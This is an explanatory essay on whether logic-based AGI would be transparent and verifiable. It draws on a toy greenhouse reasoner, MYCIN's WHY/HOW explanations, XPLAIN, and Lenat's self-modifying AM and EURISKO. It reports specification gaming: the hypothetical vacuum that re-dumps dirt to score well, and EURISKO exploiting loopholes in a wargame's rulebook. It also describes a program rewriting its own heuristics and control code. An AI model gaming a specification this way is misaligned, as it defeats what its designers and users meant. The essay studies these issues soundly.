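# Would an AGI Built on Logic Have Been Readable and Provably Safe?

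## What a logic-based AGI would be, and what it means to read or verify one

Symbolic AI, or logic-based AI, stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules in a knowledge base, and an inference engine applies the rules to derive new statements or choose an action. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats the separation of these two parts as the principle behind the whole approach. The engine contains nothing about any particular subject, so engineers can reuse it with a different knowledge base. Symbolic methods were once the computational core of AI systems, but *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how they have since moved to the interface between people and models that learn from data.

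*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Nobody has built an AGI out of logic. The idea matters because some of the first people to work on AI safety expected, or hoped, that a general AI would have beliefs, goals and inference steps that people could read and prove theorems about. A very small program can show what they had in mind.

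### Five statements about a greenhouse

Suppose a program looks after a greenhouse and has this knowledge base:

1. tank_full
2. pump_works
3. valve_open
4. water_flows, if tank_full and pump_works and valve_open
5. soil_wet, if water_flows

Statements 1 to 3 are facts. Statements 4 and 5 are rules, each with a conclusion and some conditions. In the textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe two ways of reasoning with such statements, each of which leaves a record of its steps. Forward inference starts from the facts and applies any rule whose conditions all hold, until no rule adds anything new. Backward inference starts from a question, here whether the soil is wet, and replaces each statement it has to prove with the conditions of a rule that would establish it. When nothing remains to prove, the answer is yes.

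| Step | Forwards: statement applied, and what it adds | Backwards: statement applied, and what remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing yet | soil_wet |
| 1 | statement 1 adds tank_full | statement 5 leaves water_flows |
| 2 | statement 2 adds pump_works | statement 4 leaves tank_full, pump_works, valve_open |
| 3 | statement 3 adds valve_open | statement 1 leaves pump_works, valve_open |
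| 4 | statement 4 adds water_flows | statement 2 leaves valve_open |
| 5 | statement 5 adds soil_wet | statement 3 leaves nothing: yes |

In a larger knowledge base, running forwards would derive everything that follows, relevant or not, while running backwards would consider only what is relevant to the question, though it may prove the same statement several times. With either method, a person can go back through the record. An earlier edition of the same textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a command for doing this. The user types "how" after an answer to see the rule that produced it, and can repeat the question for each condition of that rule until only plain facts are left.

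A reader can misread even this program. If asked whether the plants are healthy, it answers no. This means only that the knowledge base, which contains nothing about health, offers no proof that they are healthy, not that they are sick. The names can also mislead. As Poole and Mackworth point out, the computer has no access to the meaning of a name such as soil_wet. If that name were replaced everywhere with g17, the program would run exactly as before. Grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is supposed to stand for, lies outside the five statements. It comes from the designer who chose the words and from whatever sensor or person supplies the facts.

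### From conclusions to actions

So far the program only draws conclusions. We can turn it into an agent by closing the valve, deleting statement 3, adding opening the valve to the actions the program can take, and giving it the goal soil_wet. Backward inference runs as before and reaches valve_open, which is no longer given as a fact. Since opening the valve would make valve_open true, the program takes that action, and the record shows the steps that led to it.

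John McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program of this kind, the "advice taker". In his worked example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises cover where things are, where one can walk or drive, what going somewhere achieves, and the goal itself, written want(at(I, airport)). The program was to derive eight further propositions from these. The last is an instruction to walk from the desk to the car, and deducing it sets off the walk. McCarthy thought the intelligence of such a program would lie in the procedures that pick, out of everything in memory, the few premises worth feeding to the deduction routine, rather than in the routine itself. His later glossary, *A Lot of Concepts*, defines logical AI more generally as an approach in which an agent represents its knowledge of the world, its goals and its current situation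 as sentences in logic, and decides what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate.

A goal sorts outcomes into met and unmet. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The probabilities come from a world model, a mathematical description of how actions affect the environment. The five statements above cannot express probabilities, so this agent needs a richer language. Suppose that opening the valve for ten minutes uses 20 litres and wets the soil with probability 0.9, while opening it for an hour uses 120 litres and raises the probability to 0.99. If the utility is 100 for wet soil, minus 1 for each litre, ten minutes scores 90 − 20 = 70, an hour scores 99 − 120 = −21, and leaving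 the valve shut scores 0, so the program waters for ten minutes. If the utility function leaves out the litres, the scores for ten minutes and an hour become 90 and 99, so the program waters for an hour. Both utility functions fit on one line and anyone can read them, but the reader also needs the world model to work out which action follows.

### Four questions about such a program

Claims that logic-based AI would be "transparent" or "provably safe" often confuse four questions: whether a person can read the program's parts, whether someone who has read them can predict what the whole will do, whether anyone can prove that the program has a given property, and whether that property, once proved, secures the outcome people want in the world. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

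*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model's parts readable, or "decomposable", if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The greenhouse program easily meets this standard. For the whole model, Lipton used a stricter test, simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that this leaves little leeway. He concluded that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, since a long enough list of rules fails the test even if each rule is plain.

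Even a small set of rules can be hard to predict for a reader who understands every rule but not the order in which the engine tries them. If two harmless-looking rules are added to the greenhouse, that the pipe is full if water flows and that water flows if the pipe is full, the forward engine still stops with the right answer. But a backward engine that tries the new rule for water_flows first will replace water_flows with pipe_full, pipe_full with water_flows, and so on for ever, unless its programmer included a check for loops. (Poole and Mackworth give a similar example with just five statements.) In richer logics, no general procedure can determine in advance, for every such search, whether it will end, a limit that logicians call undecidability. It is also possible to predict a machine's behaviour without reading its workings. Alan Turing (1950), in his essay on whether machines can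 think, expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it but could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

Proof is different again, because it doesn't require anyone to read the knowledge base. For example, we can prove that forward inference never derives a falsehood from true statements. Suppose it did, and consider the first false conclusion it added. The rule that produced this conclusion had only true conditions, because they were all established before anything false was added. But a rule with true conditions and a false conclusion is itself a false statement, which contradicts the assumption that all the statements were true. We can also prove that the engine must stop, because it uses each statement at most once. Both results hold for five statements or five million. Formal verification is the rigorous form of this, a mathematical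 proof, checkable by machine, that a program or model meets a specification, which states precisely what it must or must not do.

These proofs do not establish whether the statements are true or whether the conclusions are useful. On usefulness, Turing observed that a logical system permits many next steps at each stage, and that the choices among them "make the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner" without affecting the soundness of the reasoning.

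An agent whose behaviour has been verified can still do harm in the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem for an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The harm can come from false assumptions or from wrong requirements. In the greenhouse, statement 4 assumes that the hose has not split. If it has, the program will go on deriving soil_wet, without any logical error, while the plants dry out. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can score well by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. The paper adds that nobody can verify the specification itself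 in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. Engineers call checking whether the requirements are right validation. Song and colleagues give the usual question for each kind of checking, "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

Russell and colleagues suggested that it may be practical to prove a narrower theorem, that an agent acts correctly given what it knows. This avoids part of the difficulty because the proof requires no model of the real environment. The greenhouse program would meet that standard even with the split hose.

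### Who writes the knowledge

A logic-based AGI would be the greenhouse program extended to nearly everything, but it would also have to decide which facts matter and withdraw conclusions when it learns new ones. The greenhouse program's designer decided beforehand which facts matter. McCarthy called this a bounded informatic situation and argued that no system confined to one could reach human-level ability, because a general system has to work out for itself what is relevant. In the greenhouse program, a new fact can only add to the conclusions. In everyday reasoning, learning that a hose has split should cancel the conclusion that the soil is wet. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. It makes the system harder to read, because what a rule contributes depends on what else is in the knowledge base.

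Then there is the question of where all the statements come from, and here two quite different hypotheticals go under the same name.

In one kind of logic-based AGI, people write the knowledge by hand, as they did for Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense in logical form. Each symbol has a human author who meant something by it. The obvious worry is the amount of labour. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program an adult mind if they never threw anything away. That comes to roughly a billion digits, which matches his guess at the storage the task would need. He thought a quicker method was desirable.

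Turing's alternative was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. One variant is the other hypothetical, a short, readable learning program that writes its own symbolic knowledge. Turing imagined a child machine with a complete system of logical inference "built in" and a store filled mostly with definitions and propositions. If the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, derives the instruction to do its homework, and starts. Some of its propositions would come from the teacher, and the machine would produce others itself by scientific induction. In slides on Turing's paper, Stephen Muggleton identified this variant with inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples together with background knowledge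 already in logical form.

In the self-learned version, the learning program can be clear even when the knowledge it writes is not. How readable that knowledge is depends a good deal on its vocabulary. McCarthy held in *Programs with Common Sense* that people must be able to tell a program something before it can learn it, and he later accepted the correction that a program can learn only what the language its designers gave it can express. If the program must build every new idea out of human terms, a patient reader can in principle unpack the idea, but symbols it coins freely need not match any concept a person has. Both versions can also involve self-modification, in which a system rewrites its own rules or code. McCarthy's 1958 list of requirements for human-level intelligence already included a mechanism of improvement that could itself be improved.

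### Comparing like with like

These arguments usually compare logic-based AGI with neural networks. A trained network stores a very large set of numbers, adjusted on examples during training, rather than written statements. Any one concept tends to be spread across many of these numbers. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) says that a symbolic system fits its input to a predefined vocabulary, in discrete states, whereas a network fits its input to continuous patterns learned in training.

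The greenhouse program looks much more readable than a large language model, but it does almost nothing. A fair comparison requires asking which of two systems that do the same task equally well is easier to read, predict or prove things about. This can reverse a first impression. Lipton observed that linear models, despite their reputation for clarity, often need heavily hand-engineered inputs to match a deep network's performance, and that those inputs are no longer intuitive. He thought a compact network could be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

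The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrated the rule with numbers in a comment on John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He compared a neural network with a probabilistic program, a model built from explicit variables and the probabilities that link them. If the network needs 5,000 unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and the probabilistic program needs 5, the program is obviously easier to understand. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the program still has a thousand times fewer, but presumably nobody can read either. Byrnes thought it generally plausible that the structured model would need fewer parameters. However, he expected that at the scale of AGI it would consist of billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data, unlike the handful of named variables in today's examples. His forecast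 concerns models learned from data. In a hand-written knowledge base every element has a name, but it is doubtful whether people could ever write enough of them to match what the network can do.

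## What MYCIN's explanations showed and left out, 1972 to 1993

A group at Stanford began MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on which organisms were probably causing a severe bacterial infection and which antibiotics to give. People had written and named everything in its knowledge base. By the early 1980s it had about 500 rules, which the group had worked out with specialists in infectious disease. The designers wanted doctors to be able to question MYCIN, so a doctor could type WHY or HOW during a consultation to see the rules in use.

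The answers were trace explanations, replays of rules that the program had applied or was trying to apply. They were faithful to the steps the program executed, while researchers dispute whether the reasoning that language models write out is faithful in this way. But they did not explain why a rule existed or why the program tried it when it did. William Clancey, a member of the group, discovered how much they left out when he tried to teach medical students with the same rules.

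### From a question to a diagnosis

A consultation began with a single "goal rule", which directed the program to gather information about the patient's cultures, decide whether the organisms growing in them needed treatment, consider any further organisms that circumstantial evidence suggested, and then work out the best therapy. To satisfy each clause, MYCIN reasoned backwards, like the greenhouse program, and prompted the doctor for laboratory results and anything its rules could not supply. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives a practical reason for working backwards. Because the program chose the questions, the doctor could usually answer in one word and did not have to learn a special input language.

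The greenhouse program could stop at the first proof. Most of MYCIN's rules gave only uncertain support, so it normally tried every rule that bore on a question and pooled the evidence. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

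Under one rule, for instance, steroid treatment is evidence of strength 0.4 that E. coli is causing a patient's meningitis, and under another, alcoholism is evidence of strength 0.2. If a patient certainly meets both conditions, the combined strength is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown. The arithmetic is easy to follow for two rules, but interactions among hundreds of uncertain rules can be much harder to foresee. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) also showed that the original definition of the numbers was inconsistent with the functions that combined them.

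The explanation commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an early command printed the rule under consideration in Lisp, the system's programming language. The group realised that an English version would help doctors too, and Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the system translated rules into English. Every rule was made of building blocks from a library of about 60, each with an English template containing blanks. The system translated the stored conclusion `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` as strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism was Neisseria. When an expert added a rule made of the usual blocks, nobody had to write an explanation for it.

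MYCIN also built a "history tree" as it ran. Each node held a goal, the question or rules the program had used to pursue it, and the reason any rule had failed. Typing WHY moved up the tree, from the current question to the goal it served, and typing HOW moved down, to the source of something already established. In one consultation, a doctor asked how MYCIN had established an organism's response to oxygen, and the program cited Rule 027. When the doctor asked the same about the organism's gram stain, a standard laboratory test, the program showed that the doctor had supplied the result in answer to question 11.

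### The steroids consultation

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a longer example. MYCIN has already established that a patient, J. Smith, has bacterial meningitis, but has only circumstantial evidence about which organism is causing it. Its question 23 is whether Smith is a "compromised host", someone whose defences against infection are weak. Before answering, the doctor types WHY three times.

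| WHY | Goal that the question serves | Rule that MYCIN displays |
|---|---|---|
| First | Is Smith immunosuppressed? | Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed |
| Second | Has Smith received corticosteroids? | Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely (1.0) not received corticosteroids |
| Third | Which organisms are causing the infection? | Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the type is bacterial and Smith is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for E. coli (.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (.1) |

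MYCIN's third answer also lists the first three conditions of Rule 543 as already established, so the doctor can see that only the steroid condition is unresolved. The doctor then answers no to question 23. Rule 343 concludes that Smith is not immunosuppressed, Rule 395 concludes from this that he has not received steroids, and Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition.

After the consultation, the doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. The reply is that Rule 543 could have used this information, but the rule's fourth clause was already known to be false. When the doctor asks how that was established, the program cites Rule 395 and question 23, so a reader can check every link in the reasoning.

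The reader cannot see why the links run this way. Steroids suppress the immune system, and immunosuppression is one way of becoming a compromised host. Rules 343 and 395 reverse this chain so that a "no" to one broad question saves the program from asking several narrow ones. This is reasonable, but the rules look just like statements of medical fact. If a doctor forgot about the steroids when answering question 23, MYCIN would also conclude with full certainty that Smith had received none, without asking about them directly. Someone would see the mistake in the trace only if they thought to look.

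Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, judged that MYCIN's responses accurately described a portion of its reasoning, but that a user had to ask for all the rules to understand the overall scheme. The explanation routines read the rules themselves, but not the code of the inference engine. As Scott and colleagues explain, programmers built knowledge of the engine into each routine. If someone edited a rule, the explanation changed with it, but if someone altered the engine and forgot to update the routines, the explanations could stop matching what the engine did.

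### Teaching with the rules

Clancey's tutoring program, GUIDON, was meant to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students what the experts knew. Clancey recalls in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the group expected this to be routine engineering and was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student. MYCIN answered WHY by showing which rule needed the information and what that rule concluded. A student might mean something else, such as why the rule is true or why MYCIN is asking now rather than later.

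MYCIN often asked one question before another because somebody had typed in its rule first. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which they had been entered. If it reached the alcoholism rule (Rule 535) before the steroids rule (Rule 543), it asked about drinking before steroids. In one consultation it asked about neurosurgery, then crowded living conditions, alcohol, hospital infections, inflammation of the throat, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. Doctors complained about the order of the questions, so MYCIN's developers had it ask a standard set as soon as a new culture or organism came up.

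The arbitrary order had little effect on MYCIN's conclusions, because the program went through all the relevant rules. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* counts this as an advantage, since the experts could add a rule without worrying about where it belonged. But the arbitrary order also meant that MYCIN had no plan at this level for a student to learn.

Within a rule, the author did choose the order of the conditions, for reasons the rule did not state. Rule 543 follows a plan of diagnosis, with the condition for meningitis before the one for bacterial infection, and both before the one for steroids. The alcoholism rule reflects an assumption about society. It checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, so that MYCIN does not ask whether a small child drinks. In both rules, the reader sees only a list of conditions joined by "and".

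Clancey recovered the plan by diagramming the rules with the goal rule at the top and listing the goals in the order MYCIN settled them. The program first established whether there was an infection and which kind, then whether the cultures were contaminated, whether the growth in them was significant and what the organisms were. For meningitis, it then determined whether the disease was bacterial and which bacteria to treat. A teacher might recommend this order, from general to specific, but no rule stated it, so anyone who moved a clause could change the plan without knowing it existed.

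### What the numbers meant

Most of MYCIN's certainty factors, which looked like measures of how strongly evidence supported a conclusion, also reflected the costs and benefits of treatment. The exceptions included the factors linking a patient's age to the causes of meningitis, which came from published statistics. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* illustrates the mixture with a rule that suggests treating burned patients for Pseudomonas. Other organisms can infect burns too, but Pseudomonas often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered it. The same number could also express a rule author's doubt about the rule itself, and a reader who saw 0.4 could not tell how much each of these had contributed.

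MYCIN's certainty factor combined the probability of each outcome and its value in one number, whereas an explicit utility function would have represented the value separately. Combining them could be harmless for choosing a drug but still make the explanation misleading, because a doctor who read the factor as a probability would overestimate how often Pseudomonas was the cause.

The group tested how much the exact values mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper took the ten cases from the formal evaluation of the meningitis rules and ran them again with the factors rounded to coarser scales. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. The scale with five intervals allowed only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the one with two intervals allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1.

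| Intervals on the scale | Cases, out of ten, in which the list of organisms changed | Of these, cases in which the therapy changed too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The coarsest scale rounds every certainty factor of 0.2 to 0. Apart from rules that concluded with certainty, the factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, so MYCIN lost much of its weak evidence. Its list of suspected organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs.

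*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concludes that the rules were not finely tuned and did not need to be, and suggests that therapy stayed stable because one drug can cover many organisms. If so, the stability came at least partly from the drugs' broad coverage, and a program that had to name the single most likely organism could not count on it. Ten meningitis cases are also a small sample, and rounding every certainty factor the same way does not test the effect of one badly mistaken rule. Still, the result is evidence that MYCIN's recommendations did not depend on the second decimal place of those factors.

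### The missing reasons

Clancey's best-known example is a rule that anyone can read: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The drug binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, and the program could follow the rule without it. The knowledge base also didn't include the fact that E. coli is a bacterium.

The group later added slots in which a rule's author could record a name, references to the medical literature and, for some complicated rules, a justification in ordinary prose. These could help a person who looked them up, but the inference engine could not reason with free text.

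When the group asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly did not normally go through those steps. Clancey thought that doctors had dropped the intermediate steps from their thinking as they gained experience, because those steps hardly ever change from one patient to the next. Adding the steps back also requires deciding where to stop. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule soon involves the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can discolor children's teeth.

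Clancey sorted what was missing into three kinds of knowledge, which the steroids rule illustrates:

- Strategic knowledge is the plan for what to consider and when. Here, it is the advice to look for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses.
- Structural knowledge is the classification that lets a plan find the relevant rules. It places steroids among the things that make a patient a compromised host, and the three organisms among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
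- Support knowledge is the justification of the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body without doing harm.

Clancey argued that these matter in unusual cases, and not only for teaching students, although MYCIN performed well without representing any of them separately. A doctor who knows that tetracycline can stain a child's teeth can still decide to prescribe it if the infection might kill the child. He also described a meningitis outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by Coccidioides, a fungus that patients would normally have been exposed to by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A doctor who understood how the disease spread could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them from its rules.

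The omissions also made the system harder to change. When Clancey later reorganised the rules, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to find out what the clauses were for. Terms could also drift in meaning. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and uncontaminated cultures, and nobody had to correct this because the vagueness did not harm the program's performance.

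### Code that the explanations could not reach

MYCIN's explanations of its diagnoses came from the rules that produced them. The group found the choice of drugs difficult to express as rules and first wrote it directly in Lisp, and the explanation system could not justify these decisions in the same way. This was a serious gap because the program's purpose was to recommend antibiotics.

MYCIN had to find the best drug for each likely organism while prescribing as few drugs as possible, and these aims often conflict. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that the programmers kept patching the original code for special cases until they were losing track of what a change would do. The code's logic had become too confusing to explain easily, so they started again.

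The new version first used rules to rank the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices. It then proposed combinations in a fixed order of preference, starting with one first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first and one second choice. Finally, it rejected any proposal that did not cover a likely organism, contained two drugs of the same class or was unsafe for the patient. It recommended the first proposal that passed these checks.

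Because MYCIN recorded each decision, it could now list its reasons for prescribing chloramphenicol: the drug was a treatment of choice for E. coli in meningitis, the organism was sensitive to it, nothing about the patient ruled it out, and it belonged to the smallest combination of drugs that covered all the organisms. It could also show why it had not chosen penicillin. A doctor could enter a different prescription and have the program compare the two.

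The revised algorithm was still largely a procedure rather than a set of rules. It was clear because it was deliberately divided into steps that corresponded to medical considerations, and because records were kept at each step. Each line of the old code had been just as explicit, but even its programmers could hardly follow it.

### Making the reasons explicit

Clancey's main repair was NEOMYCIN, a new version of the medical knowledge base that he was building by the end of the 1970s. It moved the plan out of the clauses of the medical rules and into separate rules about how to reason, which contained no medicine. One of these meta-rules, which comes after a rule for common causes, is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, it looks up the label "unusual causes", finds the relevant groups of organisms and investigates them. Like MYCIN,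 it saves questions by asking whether the patient is a compromised host before going into details, but in NEOMYCIN a general rule states this strategy.

NEOMYCIN could therefore relate a question to a strategy, such as grouping the possible diagnoses or narrowing them down. Diane Warner Hasling and Clancey built versions of HOW and WHY for it, and found that translating the meta-rules into English was not enough to make an explanation useful. The program also had hidden choices. The order of some meta-rules made it consider alternatives at the same level before going deeper, but nothing in the program explained this preference. Other meta-rules were in an arbitrary order because the group had no theory of which should come first. NEOMYCIN also lacked the causal knowledge to justify its medical rules.

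William Swartout (1983) designed XPLAIN to supply that kind of justification and tested it on a program for prescribing the heart drug digitalis. He compared an expert system to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder does. Whoever devises the recipe has reasons for its steps, but those reasons are then lost. His solution was to have a second program write the expert system and record how it did so.

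XPLAIN's automatic programmer started from an abstract goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and broke it down into smaller ones until it had working code. It drew on a "domain model" of medical facts and on "domain principles" for acting on them. For example, both digitalis and a low level of potassium in the blood make it more likely that stray parts of the heart will start setting its rhythm, which can be fatal. The programmer applied a principle about anticipating drug sensitivity to this fact and produced code that checks the potassium level and lowers the dose if it is low. When a doctor asked for a reason, XPLAIN could use its record of how the code was written to trace the code back to the fact and the principle.

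In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the older digitalis program and put their questions to Swartout aloud, which gave him some evidence about what doctors would want to ask. Some asked how the program calculated something, which an English translation of the code could answer. Others asked why its advice made sense, and XPLAIN handled these questions better than its predecessors. Some users were also confused about what the program's own questions meant. One was asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable and did not know what to say about kidneys that were working abnormally but not getting worse. XPLAIN did not deal with this problem, which requires a model of what the user understands by a word. The same weakness could let a doctor misjudge the question about a compromised host.

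XPLAIN's justifications also had to end at the facts and principles that people had put in. If one of these was wrong, the program could derive bad code step by step and give an equally orderly explanation of it.

By the time he wrote *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, which appeared ten years after his article on MYCIN's rules, Clancey (1993) had changed his mind about what a justification was. He had originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale, which explained why people had built the model as they had and ought to mention what had gone wrong when the previous version was used. He thought that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule were possible as circumstances changed. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and suggested that it really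 listed the group's representations of what three doctors knew.

The tetracycline rule supports his point. The fact about children's teeth is true however severe the infection is, but it justifies the rule only when the infection is mild. Clancey wrote that if he could do it again, he would give students the original MYCIN and challenge them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed and explain why.

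## EURISKO, a readable program that rewrote its own rules, 1976 to 1984

MYCIN's rules changed only when a person edited them. In the same years Douglas Lenat, also at Stanford, was building programs that added to their own explicit knowledge. One of them, AM, invented mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, could also rewrite the rules it reasoned with, so it provides early evidence of how self-modification affects a symbolic program's readability.

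### AM and why it stopped

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, treated mathematical discovery as a search guided by heuristics, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. The program, AM, started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with named slots, such as its definition, examples and generalisations. When AM had found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic proposed generalising it and attached the reason that a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. Liu explains in *Cyc*, an essay on Lenat's career, that each reason had a number. AM added up the numbers for a task's reasons to get the task's worth, and always took the task with the highest worth from its list, the agenda.

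AM created new concepts by making small edits to code. It stored the definition of a set of sets as a short Lisp test that checks whether an object is a set and whether every element of it is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for a list of lists, which AM would save as a new concept and later try to find examples of. It reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes through steps like this. Lenat supplied the familiar names. According to Liu, he regularly interrupted the program to inspect it, and when he recognised the primes under a label such as "concept-421", he renamed them. A reader who did not already know about primes would have had only the code to work out what the concept was.

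After a few hundred discoveries, AM had nothing promising left on its agenda. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If so, the two 24s cancel, and a program with a fixed stock of heuristics can expect about as many discoveries as it has heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown therefore attributed AM's limit to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. AM also stalled because its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built concepts on top of concepts, and a blind edit to half a page of Lisp rarely produces anything meaningful.

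### Making the rules editable

The obvious remedy was to let the heuristics work on one another. Lenat began trying this in 1976, and for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic then consisted of two blocks of Lisp, an IF and a THEN, many of them longer than a page, as Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983). He gradually divided these blocks among dozens of kinds of slot, each with a narrow purpose, until the average block had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Small edits then began to produce heuristics that worked. Dividing the rules this way let a person see what each piece was for, and it also let the program change a piece without ruining the whole rule.

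Lenat's log *Starting EURISKO* (1981) records a run in March of that year, in which he broke in and printed one of the heuristics. Some of its slots, with the Lisp put into words, were these:

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IsA | Heuristic, operation |
| Abbrev | "Kill a concept that leads to lots of garbage" |
| Worth | 700 |
| IfFinishedWorkingOnTask | The task created new concepts, and one of their creators has at least a set number of recorded applications, none of which led to anything with applications of its own |
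| ThenDeleteOldConcepts | If that creator's Worth is 175 or less, apply the "hindsight" rules to it, then delete it and record why |

The Abbrev slot gives the gist, but only the code shows what "lots of garbage" means.

EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics and on itself. The log includes a case in which EURISKO applied the heuristic H1 to itself. H1 was a rule to look for narrower versions of any action that sometimes produced something valuable but produced trash more than four-fifths of the time. H1's own record met that condition, so EURISKO tried to specialise it and made five variants. One had a shorter abbreviation, two had one rule's name replaced with another's, and a fourth had a 9 instead of a 13 in a printing command. Only the fifth changed the test for when the rule might apply, using direct applications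 instead of all recorded ones. Anyone can follow these edits line by line, but EURISKO still had to gather data on the variants to find out whether any of them was an improvement.

Lenat describes a plausible edit that turned out badly. A heuristic called H12 had worked well, so EURISKO tried to generalise it by changing AND to OR in the slot that tested whether it was potentially relevant. The new version passed this quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent. EURISKO also encountered an ambiguity in ordinary Lisp code, where AND sometimes joined independent tests and sometimes meant that steps had to happen in sequence. The order of clauses in MYCIN's rules also contained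 a hidden plan.

EURISKO's knowledge base also contained the loop that chose and ran tasks, whereas MYCIN's explanation routines could not read its inference engine. A user could stop EURISKO and ask what the current function was for, why the program had called it and how long it usually took. Lenat had made the control code explicit mainly so that EURISKO could improve it, but whenever the program modified that code, it introduced bugs.

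### Loopholes in a wargame

EURISKO's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat had never played it. He entered 146 concepts by hand to represent more than a hundred pages of rules, and gave the program a conventional fleet to start from. EURISKO simulated battles between variant fleets, looked for differences between winner and loser, wrote design rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested those rules in further battles.

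Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, and the game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using a mathematical model. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange it lost about 15 ships and sank 5, which left 81 against 15. After a few more rounds the enemy had no ships left. EURISKO won that year and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

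Lenat admitted that these discoveries were about the rulebook and had little to do with real naval design. One rule cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Everyone in the tournament could read that rule, but the people who wrote it had not foreseen what a search through its consequences would find. Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, because the program had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

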